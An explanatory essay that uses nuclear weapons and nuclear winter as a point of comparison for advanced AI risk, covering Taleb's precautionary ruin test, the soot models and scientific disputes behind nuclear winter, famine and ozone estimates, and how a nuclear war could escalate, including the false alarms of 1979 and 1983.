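# Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter as a comparison for advanced AI

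## The test for systemic ruin and its verdict on nuclear power

A war fought with many nuclear weapons could do harm far beyond the places they hit, because smoke from burning cities might cool and darken the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter. People who warn about advanced AI (systems at or beyond the most capable of 2026) often compare it to nuclear weapons, meaning that it too could do damage on the scale of civilisation.

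One way to check a claim of that size is to apply the ruin test that Nassim Taleb, a theorist of risk and extreme events, devised with four co-authors. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that precaution should override the ordinary weighing of costs against benefits only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They concluded that genetically modified crops meet this condition and that nuclear power on a small scale does not. They did not discuss nuclear weapons, so their verdict on nuclear power does not carry over to the comparison that writers on AI make with the bomb.

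### Reactors, bombs and current arsenals

Reactors and atomic bombs both run on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and frees more neutrons, which split further nuclei. As the US government's Office of Nuclear Energy explained in *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023), a bomb releases as much energy as possible in an instant, while a reactor gives off heat steadily for years. A reactor has control rods to limit the reaction and a containment structure around it. The two also use different fuel. Mined uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and enrichment raises the share of the more reactive uranium-235 to roughly 3 to 5% for commercial power stations and over 90% for weapons, which can also use plutonium.

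Steam can still blow a reactor apart, but *Trick Question* (Arizona PSR, 2023) points out that even reactors with highly enriched fuel cannot compress it fast enough for a nuclear explosion. The difference in enrichment between reactor fuel and weapons fuel is not a clean dividing line, since all uranium enriched to 20% or more is potentially usable in a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

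Russia and the United States own most of the world's nuclear weapons, and China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea own the rest. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were mostly retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total was more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, L'Orient Today reported in *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The total is still falling slowly, but the number available for use rose by 141 in the latest yearly count.

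States justify these arsenals mainly by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. Deterrence requires others to believe that the weapons might be used. Reactors have no equivalent, because their owners want electricity and gain nothing from the threat of an accident. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says some world leaders now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. He thinks relying on them more could significantly increase nuclear risks.

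### How the test works

Taleb and his co-authors start with ruin, a problem familiar to insurers and gamblers. They define it as a loss from which a system can never recover. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has to stop playing, however good the next hand would have been. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a line that a process can cross in only one direction. Extinction is the biological example.

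Repetition makes small risks of ruin dangerous. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the one-in-ten-thousand risk that Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, the chance of ruin is about 10% after a thousand exposures, 63% after ten thousand, and above 99% after fifty thousand. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That goes a little further than the arithmetic, which holds only if the risk keeps recurring at about the same size. If people reduce *p* fast enough between exposures, the total chance of ruin can stay well below 1, and a risk they take only once does not accumulate.

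A second argument concerns the size of the loss. Taleb and his co-authors measure harm as the level of destruction added up over all the time it lasts. Permanent destruction is then an infinite harm, and it stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. No finite benefit can balance it, which is why they say cost-benefit analysis breaks down when ruin is possible. Taken literally, the measure would make even a trivial permanent loss infinite, but they restrict the argument to the complete destruction of a system or of some irreplaceable part of it. They also insist that destroying everything is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because the future is lost along with the people alive at the time. This distinction matters for nuclear war, because a war that killed all of humanity would count as ruin and one that killed most of it would not.

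The test requires harm to be systemic as well as ruinous, since individuals and firms are ruined every day. Systemic harm spreads through connections until it can affect the whole, while local harm, however severe, stays within a bounded place or group. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but other pedestrians do not die as a result, and some may take more care. Taleb and colleagues maintain that analysts can tell the two kinds of harm apart by studying how a system is connected, without knowing exactly what will go wrong or how likely it is. That would make the test usable where there are no past cases to count, which is much of its appeal. However, a system's connections show only that harm could spread, not whether it would still be ruinous when it reached the rest of the system.

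The remaining ingredient is fat tails, a statistical pattern in which one extreme case can outweigh all the others together. Wealth has fat tails, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Body weight has thin tails because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so no single person can dominate the total weight of a crowd. Formally, a quantity is fat-tailed if the probability that the sum of many draws passes some very high level becomes practically equal to the probability that the largest draw passes it by itself. A long calm record is then poor evidence of safety, because the event that matters most may not have happened yet. Taleb and his co-authors give the example of the 2008 financial crash, before which two decades of stable data had reassured the banks while the links between them grew.

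Combining the two distinctions gives four quadrants, with a different policy for each.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, but with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, but with rigorous risk management | Precaution decides |

In the fourth quadrant, at the bottom right, the burden of proof shifts from the activity's opponents to its proponents, who must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

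The table is looser than the paper's argument because it has no row for irreversibility. A financial crisis belongs in the table's fourth quadrant because it has fat tails and wide reach, even though economies recover from financial crises. The text of the paper reserves precaution for harm that is systemic and could also end in total, irreversible ruin. Nuclear weapons should be judged by this stricter test, because the prospect of recovery is among the most disputed questions about nuclear war.

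### Why nuclear power passed

Taleb and colleagues accept that meltdowns, radiation releases and waste can do great damage, and that some waste stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. They still argue for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because researchers have studied the dangers of radiation extensively, which gives the risks a known statistical structure, and because the damage from local use falls far short of global scale. They never assign nuclear power to a quadrant, but their call for serious and trustworthy risk management suggests the one for fat tails and local exposure.

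Taleb disclosed that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry association, had paid him for lecturing on risk in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. But the verdict does not depend on his judgment alone. His co-author Rupert Read, a philosopher and critic of nuclear power, examined it with Phil Hutchinson in The Philosophers' Magazine. They found a precautionary case against nuclear power but "not a decisive case", since the risk of utter ruin to civilisation was "probably negligible". They rejected it on other grounds, chiefly that it leaves thousands of later generations with the waste and concentrates power in a few large companies.

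The verdict covers only small amounts of nuclear energy. In large quantities, Taleb and colleagues write, "we should worry about an unseen risk from nuclear energy" and apply precaution. They give no threshold, saying only that direct analysis should find it and ensure that the threats stay local. In *Risky Business*, a later restatement of the argument, Read and Burnham accordingly write that the principle would "certainly" ban genetically modified crops and "possibly" ban nuclear power.

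The paper does not spell out where "large" begins. The world already had more than 400 commercial reactors in 2023, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy. In *Ruin is forever*, a review of the paper in Resilience, a commentator called the nuclear verdict surprising and wondered whether Fukushima counted as small-scale, given that its effects were worldwide, if slight in most places. The rest of the paper suggests an answer. It argues that harm grows faster than its cause, so one big stone does more injury than the same weight of pebbles, and that risks become dangerous in aggregate when they are linked. On that reasoning, 400 reactors that fail independently amount to 400 local risks, and the larger danger would be a single cause, such as a flaw in a shared design, that could make many fail at once.

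Genetically modified crops differ from nuclear power because they reproduce and cross with wild plants. Taleb and colleagues argue that even a small planting could therefore start a spread that nobody can reverse. Growing a single crop over huge areas and putting it into most processed food also exposes nearly everyone to the same mistake.

### The missing weapons and the route through the air

The short version of the 2014 paper does not mention nuclear weapons in its main text or its three appendices (on medical treatments that backfired, the definition of fat tails and the mathematics of fragility). Taleb's reply to critics, *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, refers to a longer version on his website with more appendices. *The Precautionary Principle*, the project page by Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, marks the paper as under revision.

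The short version comes closest to mentioning nuclear weapons in a list of that year's headlines: Russia in Ukraine, Ebola, the Islamic State in Iraq, North Korea, and Israel and the Palestinians. Three of the states involved have nuclear weapons. Taleb and colleagues accept that such local events can have global repercussions, but they rank them below threats to ecological and human survival. They compare people who follow only the headlines to passengers on the Titanic worrying about the wine.

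The omission may stem partly from the paper's framing of precaution as a guard against the unexpected side effects of a decision. A meltdown is a side effect of making electricity, whereas nuclear weapons are meant to destroy cities, and that harm can be foreseen without a theory of hidden risk. But a nuclear war could also have side effects, and the paper contains relevant material that it does not apply to them.

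Taleb and colleagues argue that life on Earth has lasted because nature is full of barriers. Oceans, deserts and mountains keep most disturbances local, and even the largest forest fires are small compared with the planet. The exceptions are mass extinctions, which have come at intervals of millions of years. In a leading scenario, a meteor strike or volcanic eruption throws up gas, ash and dust, which the atmosphere carries around the globe. They add that nobody knows how far such shocks account for the record, as opposed to chains of extinctions among species that depend on one another. The atmosphere is still a physical route by which damage to one region can harm all of them, and soot from burning cities would have to spread the same way.

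### If ruin costs infinitely much, what is allowed?

The main objection to the test is that it treats ruin as infinitely bad. Suppose one policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and another has a one-in-two chance. If ruin is infinitely bad, both policies have the same infinite expected harm, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer the first. Almost every course of action, including doing nothing, also carries some risk of ruin, so a rule against every such risk would forbid almost all of them.

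Alan Forrester argues that doing nothing is also dangerous in *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper*, on the blog Conjectures and Refutations. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he argues that existing knowledge is full of errors, any of which might destroy civilisation, and that only new knowledge can correct them, so a society that stands still for safety's sake keeps all the dangers it has not yet discovered. *Precautions & nature* argues more generally that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent.

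Taleb and his co-authors have a partial answer. They say some risks are zero for practical purposes because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so there is no need to worry that a trivial act such as scratching one's nose might end the world. In the *Reflections*, Taleb calls the appeal to progress sophistry, arguing that nearly all new technologies fail, and says a rational critic would show that some activity has thin tails or no systemic effects. Neither reply helps someone who must choose between two courses that both carry a real chance of ruin.

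The test can still work despite this if its users give up the infinities and rank options first by their probability of ruin, using ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. An option with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin then ranks above one with a one-in-two chance, as it should. But the tiniest reduction in the risk of ruin also outweighs any amount of ordinary good, and few people live or govern that way. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved results that show how hard it is to reconcile two plausible versions of the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and everyday goods. The difficulty arises again with deterrence, whose defenders hold that giving up nuclear weapons would make a ruinous war more likely.

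## Nuclear winter: how smoke from burning cities could cool the planet

The heat and blast of a nuclear weapon act over kilometres, and most of the radioactive contamination stays near the explosion, so soot is the main way a nuclear war could seriously harm countries that nobody bombed. Rain washes low smoke out of the air within days or weeks, which would keep its effects mostly regional, but soot that rises above the weather can spread around the world and dim the sunlight for years. Climate scientists largely agree about what would happen if a lot of soot got that high, but they disagree about how much soot would get there.

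### How smoke gets above the weather

The flash of a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some of these fires, but it also breaks buildings open and starts new fires in the wreckage. Scientists do not yet understand how these effects combine. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists this among many gaps in knowledge. The US Congress ordered the review from the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body.

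If a city contains enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm. Hot air rises in a single column, and air rushes in from every side to replace it. This inward wind stops the fire from spreading, but nearly everything combustible inside it burns. Other large urban fires move along a front with the wind. A firestorm matters more for the climate because its concentrated heat pushes smoke higher. Over Hamburg, where incendiary bombs started a firestorm in July 1943, the smoke rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. An atomic bomb on a city does not always start a firestorm. Hiroshima had one, but Nagasaki did not, and its fire covered only about a quarter as much ground. The National Academies mention three possible reasons: less fuel, more firebreaks, and hills that shielded some districts from the flash.

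The weather also affects how high the smoke rises. Wind mixes cool air into the rising column, which reduces its height. Moisture can add several kilometres, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in the cooling air. Condensation can also produce rain that brings some of the smoke straight back down.

Smoke has to rise above the tropopause to stay in the air for long. The tropopause lies about 7 kilometres up at the poles and as much as 20 kilometres up at the equator. In the troposphere, below it, air gets colder with height, so warm air from the ground keeps rising and forms clouds and rain. Cloud droplets take in smoke particles and falling rain picks up more, so particles that absorb water last only about a week. In the stratosphere, above the tropopause, ozone absorbs sunlight and makes the air warmer with height. Warm air lying on top of cooler air hardly mixes with it,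 and there is too little water for rain. Soot can leave only by sinking, which takes small particles a very long time. In still air at ground level, a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across falls about three metres a day.

Sunlight also makes smoke rise. Black carbon, the dark part of smoke, absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke with it. Researchers watched smoke from the Australian wildfires climb from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, so this self-lofting is well established. However, that smoke was only about 2.5% black carbon, and the rest was organic carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer. Nobody knows what the proportion would be in smoke from a burning modern city.

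The Australian fires also give a rough idea of how much smoke is lost before it reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimated that about a quarter of the smoke got there, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate.

A thick layer of soot would cool the land quickly and the oceans more slowly, and the oceans would then take years to warm up again. Weaker sunlight evaporates less water, so rainfall would change within about two weeks. Crops would get less light, less warmth and in many places less rain, all in the same season, and farmers would have no time to prepare.

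### From the 1983 study to the revival of 2007

The idea began in 1982, when the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that nuclear weapons would start forest fires whose smoke would hide the Sun for the weeks they burned. The following year Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan studied cities, which contain far more fuel per unit of area. They calculated that urban smoke in the upper troposphere could severely change the climate, and that firestorms could put smoke into the stratosphere, where it would last much longer. They called the result nuclear winter.

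Their climate model was simple and left out the winds and the oceans. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) describes how other groups soon added some of what was missing. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation in 1983 and found that the oceans would moderate the cooling but that the continents would still get much colder. In 1985 Malone and colleagues added rain and moving smoke, and found that sunlight could lift smoke out of the troposphere before rain removed it.

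According to Ross's history of the debate, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), large American and international studies later in the decade softened the most extreme forecasts of freezing but kept the main conclusion. The subject then received little attention for almost two decades as the Cold War ended and arsenals shrank.

The idea of nuclear winter came back in 2007, when Toon, Turco, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others applied modern climate models to it. They simulated a superpower war again with the smaller arsenals of the time and still found cooling on the scale of the last ice age. They also studied smaller wars. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, argued that a regional war with 100 Hiroshima-size weapons would threaten the whole world by cooling it and destroying ozone. This was a much bolder claim than the 1983 one,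 because it meant that two countries with small arsenals could harm everyone else.

### A small war and a large one

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and nine colleagues published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine in 2022. They simulated the climate after six different amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 teragrams, reached the upper atmosphere, then fed the results into models of the main crops and of ocean fishing. For the smallest amount, they assumed a war between India and Pakistan. For the largest, they assumed a war between the United States and Russia in which bombs also fall on China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain.

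| | India-Pakistan war | US-Russian war |
|---|---|---|
| Soot injection | 5 teragrams | 150 teragrams |
| Weapons on urban targets | 100, of 15 kilotons each | 4,400, of 100 kilotons each |
| Deaths from the explosions | 27 million | 360 million |
| Greatest average cooling over farmland | 1.5 °C | 14.8 °C |
| Fall in calories from the main crops | 7% (average of first five years) | about 90% (after three to four years) |
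| People without food at the end of the second year | 255 million | 5.3 billion |

A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The 7% fall would be larger than any drop in the world's harvests since records began in 1961.

Coupe and colleagues describe the climate after the larger war in more detail, comparing a new simulation of 150 teragrams of smoke with one from 2007 that used a different climate model. In both, smoke covered much of the Northern Hemisphere within a week or so and then drifted south. Sunlight at the ground fell to between 30 and 40% of normal in the first six months, and in the newer model it stayed below 40% for three years. Global temperatures were about 9.5 °C below normal after one year, whereas during the last ice age the world was about 5 °C cooler than now. Much of the Northern Hemisphere had frost in summer, and rainfall dropped by about 58% worldwide,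 according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

In the newer model, soot particles could clump together, which made them sink sooner. About 37% of the soot remained after 3.5 years, a level the older model reached after 4.6 years. The cooling was no milder, because the clumps also blocked more light while they were in the air. Sunlight recovered after about ten years, but the oceans and the extra sea ice kept the world half a degree to a degree cooler for up to 15 years.

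The two models' agreement is reassuring about the climate physics, but it isn't evidence about the amount of soot. The researchers gave both models the same 150 teragrams and placed it high in the atmosphere from the start.

The famine figures depend on further assumptions, mainly about trade and stored food. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop exporting food as soon as their own harvests failed, and that people would eat all stored food in the first year, which is why they counted deaths at the end of the second year. In the version shown in the table, half of the grain that normally goes to livestock feeds people instead. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. This results in fewer deaths than equal shares would, since equal shares would leave everyone in the hungriest countries with too little to live on.

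For the small war, the halt in trade may matter more than the cold. Xia and colleagues calculated that if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, the world could feed 94.8% of people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5-teragram case, which assumes that people also eat some of the animals' grain. If countries shared food evenly after a 5-teragram war, there would be enough for everyone to live and work normally. There would be enough even at 47 teragrams, provided that people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home.

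After the 150-teragram war, the world's supply of food calories would fall by 71 to 81%, depending on how people use feed and waste, so no amount of sharing would be enough. Most countries could keep fewer than a quarter of their people alive, with Australia and New Zealand among the exceptions. The small war would cause a global famine only if governments responded badly, but the large war would cause one regardless of their response, as long as the soot estimate is right.

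The finding that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, which news reports often repeat, comes from much larger versions of the war. These involve 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each and put 37 or 47 teragrams of soot into the stratosphere. The largest scenario also calls for some caution because it involves 4,400 weapons used on cities and industry, more than all the warheads now deployed worldwide, although thousands more are in storage.

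Xia and her colleagues left out factors that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, contaminated soil and extra ultraviolet light. They also left out adaptations that would ease it, including hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that grow with little light. They did not estimate which group of omissions would have the larger effect.

### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

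Soot in the stratosphere would also damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Even 5 teragrams of soot could warm parts of the stratosphere by more than 50 °C, and the reactions that destroy ozone run faster in warmer air. Nitrogen oxides from nuclear fireballs would also destroy ozone, as would chlorine and bromine from plastics and other materials in burning cities.

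Estimates of the ozone loss from a 5-teragram war vary widely. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Mills and colleagues estimated 20 to 25% in 2014, and Bardeen and colleagues estimated about 25% in 2021. Yook and colleagues raised the figure to about 40% in 2025 by adding the chlorine and bromine. In 2026, a team including Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal got about 12% from a simulation that included organic carbon.

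Zhuo's team also found that location matters. Le Page (2026) reported in the New Scientist article *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* that rising air in the tropics carried the pollution from an India-Pakistan war higher and kept it up longer. The war did as much harm to ozone as a US-Russian war that released about three times as much soot (16 teragrams). Those 16 teragrams are only about a tenth of what Xia and Coupe assumed for a US-Russian war, which shows how widely starting assumptions can differ.

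Xu and colleagues also estimated deaths from skin cancer. After a 5-teragram war, they found between 5,300 and 9,800 extra deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century, because a few years of strong ultraviolet light raise a person's risk for life. After a 150-teragram war, they found about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years, because the smoke itself blocks ultraviolet light. The danger from ultraviolet light comes later, as the soot thins out before the ozone recovers. Six to ten years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

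All of these numbers are based on the population in 2000, without subtracting people killed by the war or by hunger. They are far smaller than the famine estimates. Ultraviolet light would probably do more harm through its effects on crops and on the plankton at the base of the ocean's food chain, just as sunlight returned and farmers tried to start again. Xu and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured the harm to agriculture.

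### The dispute over soot

All these forecasts start with a quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere. To estimate it, researchers in effect multiply five numbers:

soot above the weather = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

Because the five numbers are multiplied together, if each could be off by a factor of two, the answer could be up to 32 times too high or too low. For the war between India and Pakistan, Toon, Robock and their colleagues assumed that about 250 teragrams of fuel would burn and that 2% of it would become black carbon, which gives 5 teragrams. They then placed the soot near the top of the troposphere.

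A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, tried to model the missing steps. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) simulated the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke in the same war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The remaining effect on temperature was small, lasted no more than five years and showed up mainly in the far north.

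Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the Los Alamos work with a 2014 study by Mills and colleagues and traced the disagreement to the soot and the kind of fire that each team expected. The climate model was not the source, since Reisner's team got similar cooling when they put 5 teragrams of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, as the earlier studies had done.

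The similar totals of 3.7 and 5 teragrams come from very different fires. Reisner's team counted all of the burned fuel as soot to get an upper limit, while Toon's group had counted 2%. The fires in Reisner's study must therefore have burned far less fuel, and so given off far less heat to lift the smoke.

In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release, and stopped the simulation too early. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos scientists said they had now tried a range of fuel loads. They argued that their wind of 2.4 metres a second was light enough for a firestorm, and that the early part of a fire produces most of the soot that can reach high altitudes. They agreed that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that this was realistic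 because the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities consist mostly of concrete. They acknowledged that the heat from clouds needed more research, which is a serious concession because condensing moisture can raise a plume by several kilometres.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, simulated how the amount of fuel burned affects the smoke and the climate. When fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When 100 fires burned at once, each consuming 160 kilograms per square metre like the great firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the Earth's surface cooled. The soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier work.

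The difference therefore comes from how much fuel burns per square metre, which determines both how much soot a fire makes and how high the soot rises. Under the ruin test, the same 100 bombs do local harm at one end of Livermore's range and could do systemic harm at the other. Researchers could find out where real cities fall in that range by measuring buildings and their contents, but they have done little of this so far. The National Academies found that scientists know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests and countryside.

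None of these three studies from the weapons laboratories simulated a war between the United States and Russia. Such a war would start many more fires, and its larger weapons would burn larger areas, so a low estimate for 100 small bombs does not rule out a high one for thousands of larger bombs. But the 150-teragram estimate relies on the same kind of multiplication, and the doubts about fuel and height apply to it too. Reisner told Eos that the effect of a nuclear exchange on the climate was still unresolved.

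### Do the findings follow the employer?

Some critics attribute the dispute to where the scientists work. Ross, a historian of science at Georgetown University, argues that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects on the climate, while researchers at the weapons laboratories have generally played them down. He thinks the laboratories have a stake in the answer because they stand to gain from a strategy that includes threatening a first strike. That threat makes little sense if even a successful strike would starve the country that launched it.

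Ross finds the same split in the 1980s. Sagan argued that nuclear winter made a first strike suicidal. Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who championed American nuclear superiority, called Sagan a propagandist. Teller did not directly deny that the climate would cool, but said there was too much uncertainty to know. Ross complains that the laboratories still do not work with the civilian researchers, although the laboratories have far more money and could help design models that both sides would trust.

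The pattern Ross describes is real, but it fits the recent results only loosely. Scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that fires with enough fuel would cool the planet, and the Los Alamos team reproduced the earlier cooling when they used the earlier soot assumptions. Many of the civilian scientists believe that their results weaken the case for a first strike, and Ross accepts that neither camp has been politically neutral. An employer's interests could well influence which fuel load a team thinks is reasonable. That would be a good reason to have outsiders measure the fuel, but it would not show which fuel load is right.

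### What the National Academies concluded

In June 2025, the National Academies delivered an independent report that Congress had requested. Their committee set out four scenarios for other scientists to model: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a more limited one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. The committee thought each country was more likely to use about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter others than to fire everything, as some older studies had assumed. It also wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities, because the mix would greatly affect the amount of soot.

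The committee's central finding was that uncertainty accumulates along the chain from explosion to famine, since each step takes its inputs from the one before. Scientists understand the middle of the chain fairly well, where physics determines how the climate responds to a given amount of smoke. They know little about how modern cities burn, and even less about how governments, markets and frightened people would behave. The committee said these gaps "fundamentally constrain" any precise forecast for a particular war. It did no modelling of its own, did not say how any of the four wars would affect the climate, and endorsed neither side in the dispute over soot.

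The errors the committee identified go in both directions, so they do not show that nuclear winter is unlikely. Assuming that smoke is pure black carbon probably exaggerates how high it would climb and how long it would stay. But the ozone studies the committee reviewed left out reactions with chlorine on the surface of smoke particles, which could make ozone losses larger. Most researchers also fixed the height of the smoke in advance instead of testing a range of heights, so the published results do not show how likely the bad cases are.

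The committee's main recommendation was that different groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results step by step, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. This would at least show which disagreements come from the models and which from their inputs.

The United Nations is preparing its own assessment. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale, over periods from days to decades. Its report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The panel will also study radiation, which Congress had left out of the American study. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, Ross notes, and the United States abstained. The UN last studied the subject in 1988. At a meeting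 in April 2026, the panel's chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, said that knowledge of atmospheric chemistry and health had become much deeper since the earlier UN studies, according to *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026), an account by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works for disarmament.

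## Escalation: whether one nuclear strike would lead to many

Under the ruin test, a single nuclear weapon used on a city would be a local disaster, however many people it killed. Even the boldest claims about nuclear winter assume that about a hundred weapons or more are used on cities. A strike in one region could therefore harm everyone only if someone fired many more weapons and enough smoke rose. Whether they would produce enough smoke is a question of physics, but whether anyone fires them depends on a small number of people, who may have minutes to decide and little reliable information.

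### Why a nuclear war might grow

The simplest way one nuclear strike could lead to many is retaliation, and deterrence depends on the threat of it. If someone strikes anyway, the state that made the threat has to carry it out or let its allies and enemies see that it was empty. Experts in workshops for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) generally thought that a US president facing this choice would care little about preserving the taboo on nuclear weapons, and might care more about keeping American security guarantees believable.

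A government may also launch its missiles because it thinks an enemy strike could otherwise destroy most of them. The enemy knows this and has a reason to strike sooner, so fear can build on both sides even when neither wants a nuclear war. Conventional bombing of missile bases or command posts could start this process. The pressure to launch early is greatest for governments with small arsenals at known locations. Missile submarines reduce it because they are hard to find.

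False warnings are dangerous because a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour. A state that waits for the first explosion may lose weapons, which gives it a reason to fire on a warning, even though it may be answering an attack that never happened.

Communication can fail even when the warning systems work. The Carnegie participants recommended hotlines but recognised that an adversary might not answer, fighting might cut the line, and the two sides might not believe each other. An adversary's actions are also hard to interpret. The participants listed many reasons for putting nuclear forces on alert, including impressing people at home, protecting the weapons, frightening the other side's allies and practising. Someone looking at satellite images of missiles being moved cannot tell which reason applies.

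Alliances bring more states into a war. In 1914 they turned an assassination in Sarajevo into a war across much of Europe. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that international orders such as the Western one mostly keep peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely.

Nuclear guarantees add a further risk, because a country that promises to defend an ally may move nuclear weapons closer to the fighting. Forecasters surveyed for *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1% if it did not. Their estimates fit a model in which a crisis raises the risk only by making deployment more likely. For example, they estimated that a Chinese takeover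 of Taiwan would raise the chance of deployment to 38%, and 38% of 3.4 plus 62% of 1.1 is almost exactly the 2% risk of nuclear use they gave for that case. A real war over Taiwan could surely turn nuclear in other ways, so some of the danger that the model attributes to deployment probably comes from the crisis itself.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, and found no sign of an attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers were able to identify the false alarm because the error had not affected the satellites and radars.

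The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no confirmation from ground radar and only a few minutes to decide. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Petrov later said that he did not fully trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

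Petrov's judgment kept the 1983 false alarm from being reported as an attack, but he relied on the small size of the apparent attack. The 1979 display showed a large one, so the same reasoning would not have identified it as false. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, others above him would still have had to decide, and the Soviet leadership might not have fired. Both alarms came in peacetime, when a surprise attack seemed unlikely. An officer who saw the same display in the middle of a war, with nuclear weapons already in use and some of the radars destroyed, would have much less reason to doubt it.

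### What might stop it early

Limited aims are one barrier to escalation, because a government fighting over an island or a stretch of border has a reason to stop well before it risks its own cities. Fear of retaliation can also restrain it, and that fear persists after the first nuclear strike because each side still has most of what it values to lose.

Governments have already acted on this fear. The Carnegie study cites journalist Bob Woodward's report that in late 2022 US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops at Kherson. The Biden administration apparently responded with a diplomatic campaign warning Moscow of the consequences. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said such worries were part of why the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Although nobody knows whether Russia would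 have used nuclear weapons, the episode shows leaders changing course because of a nuclear risk before any strike occurred.

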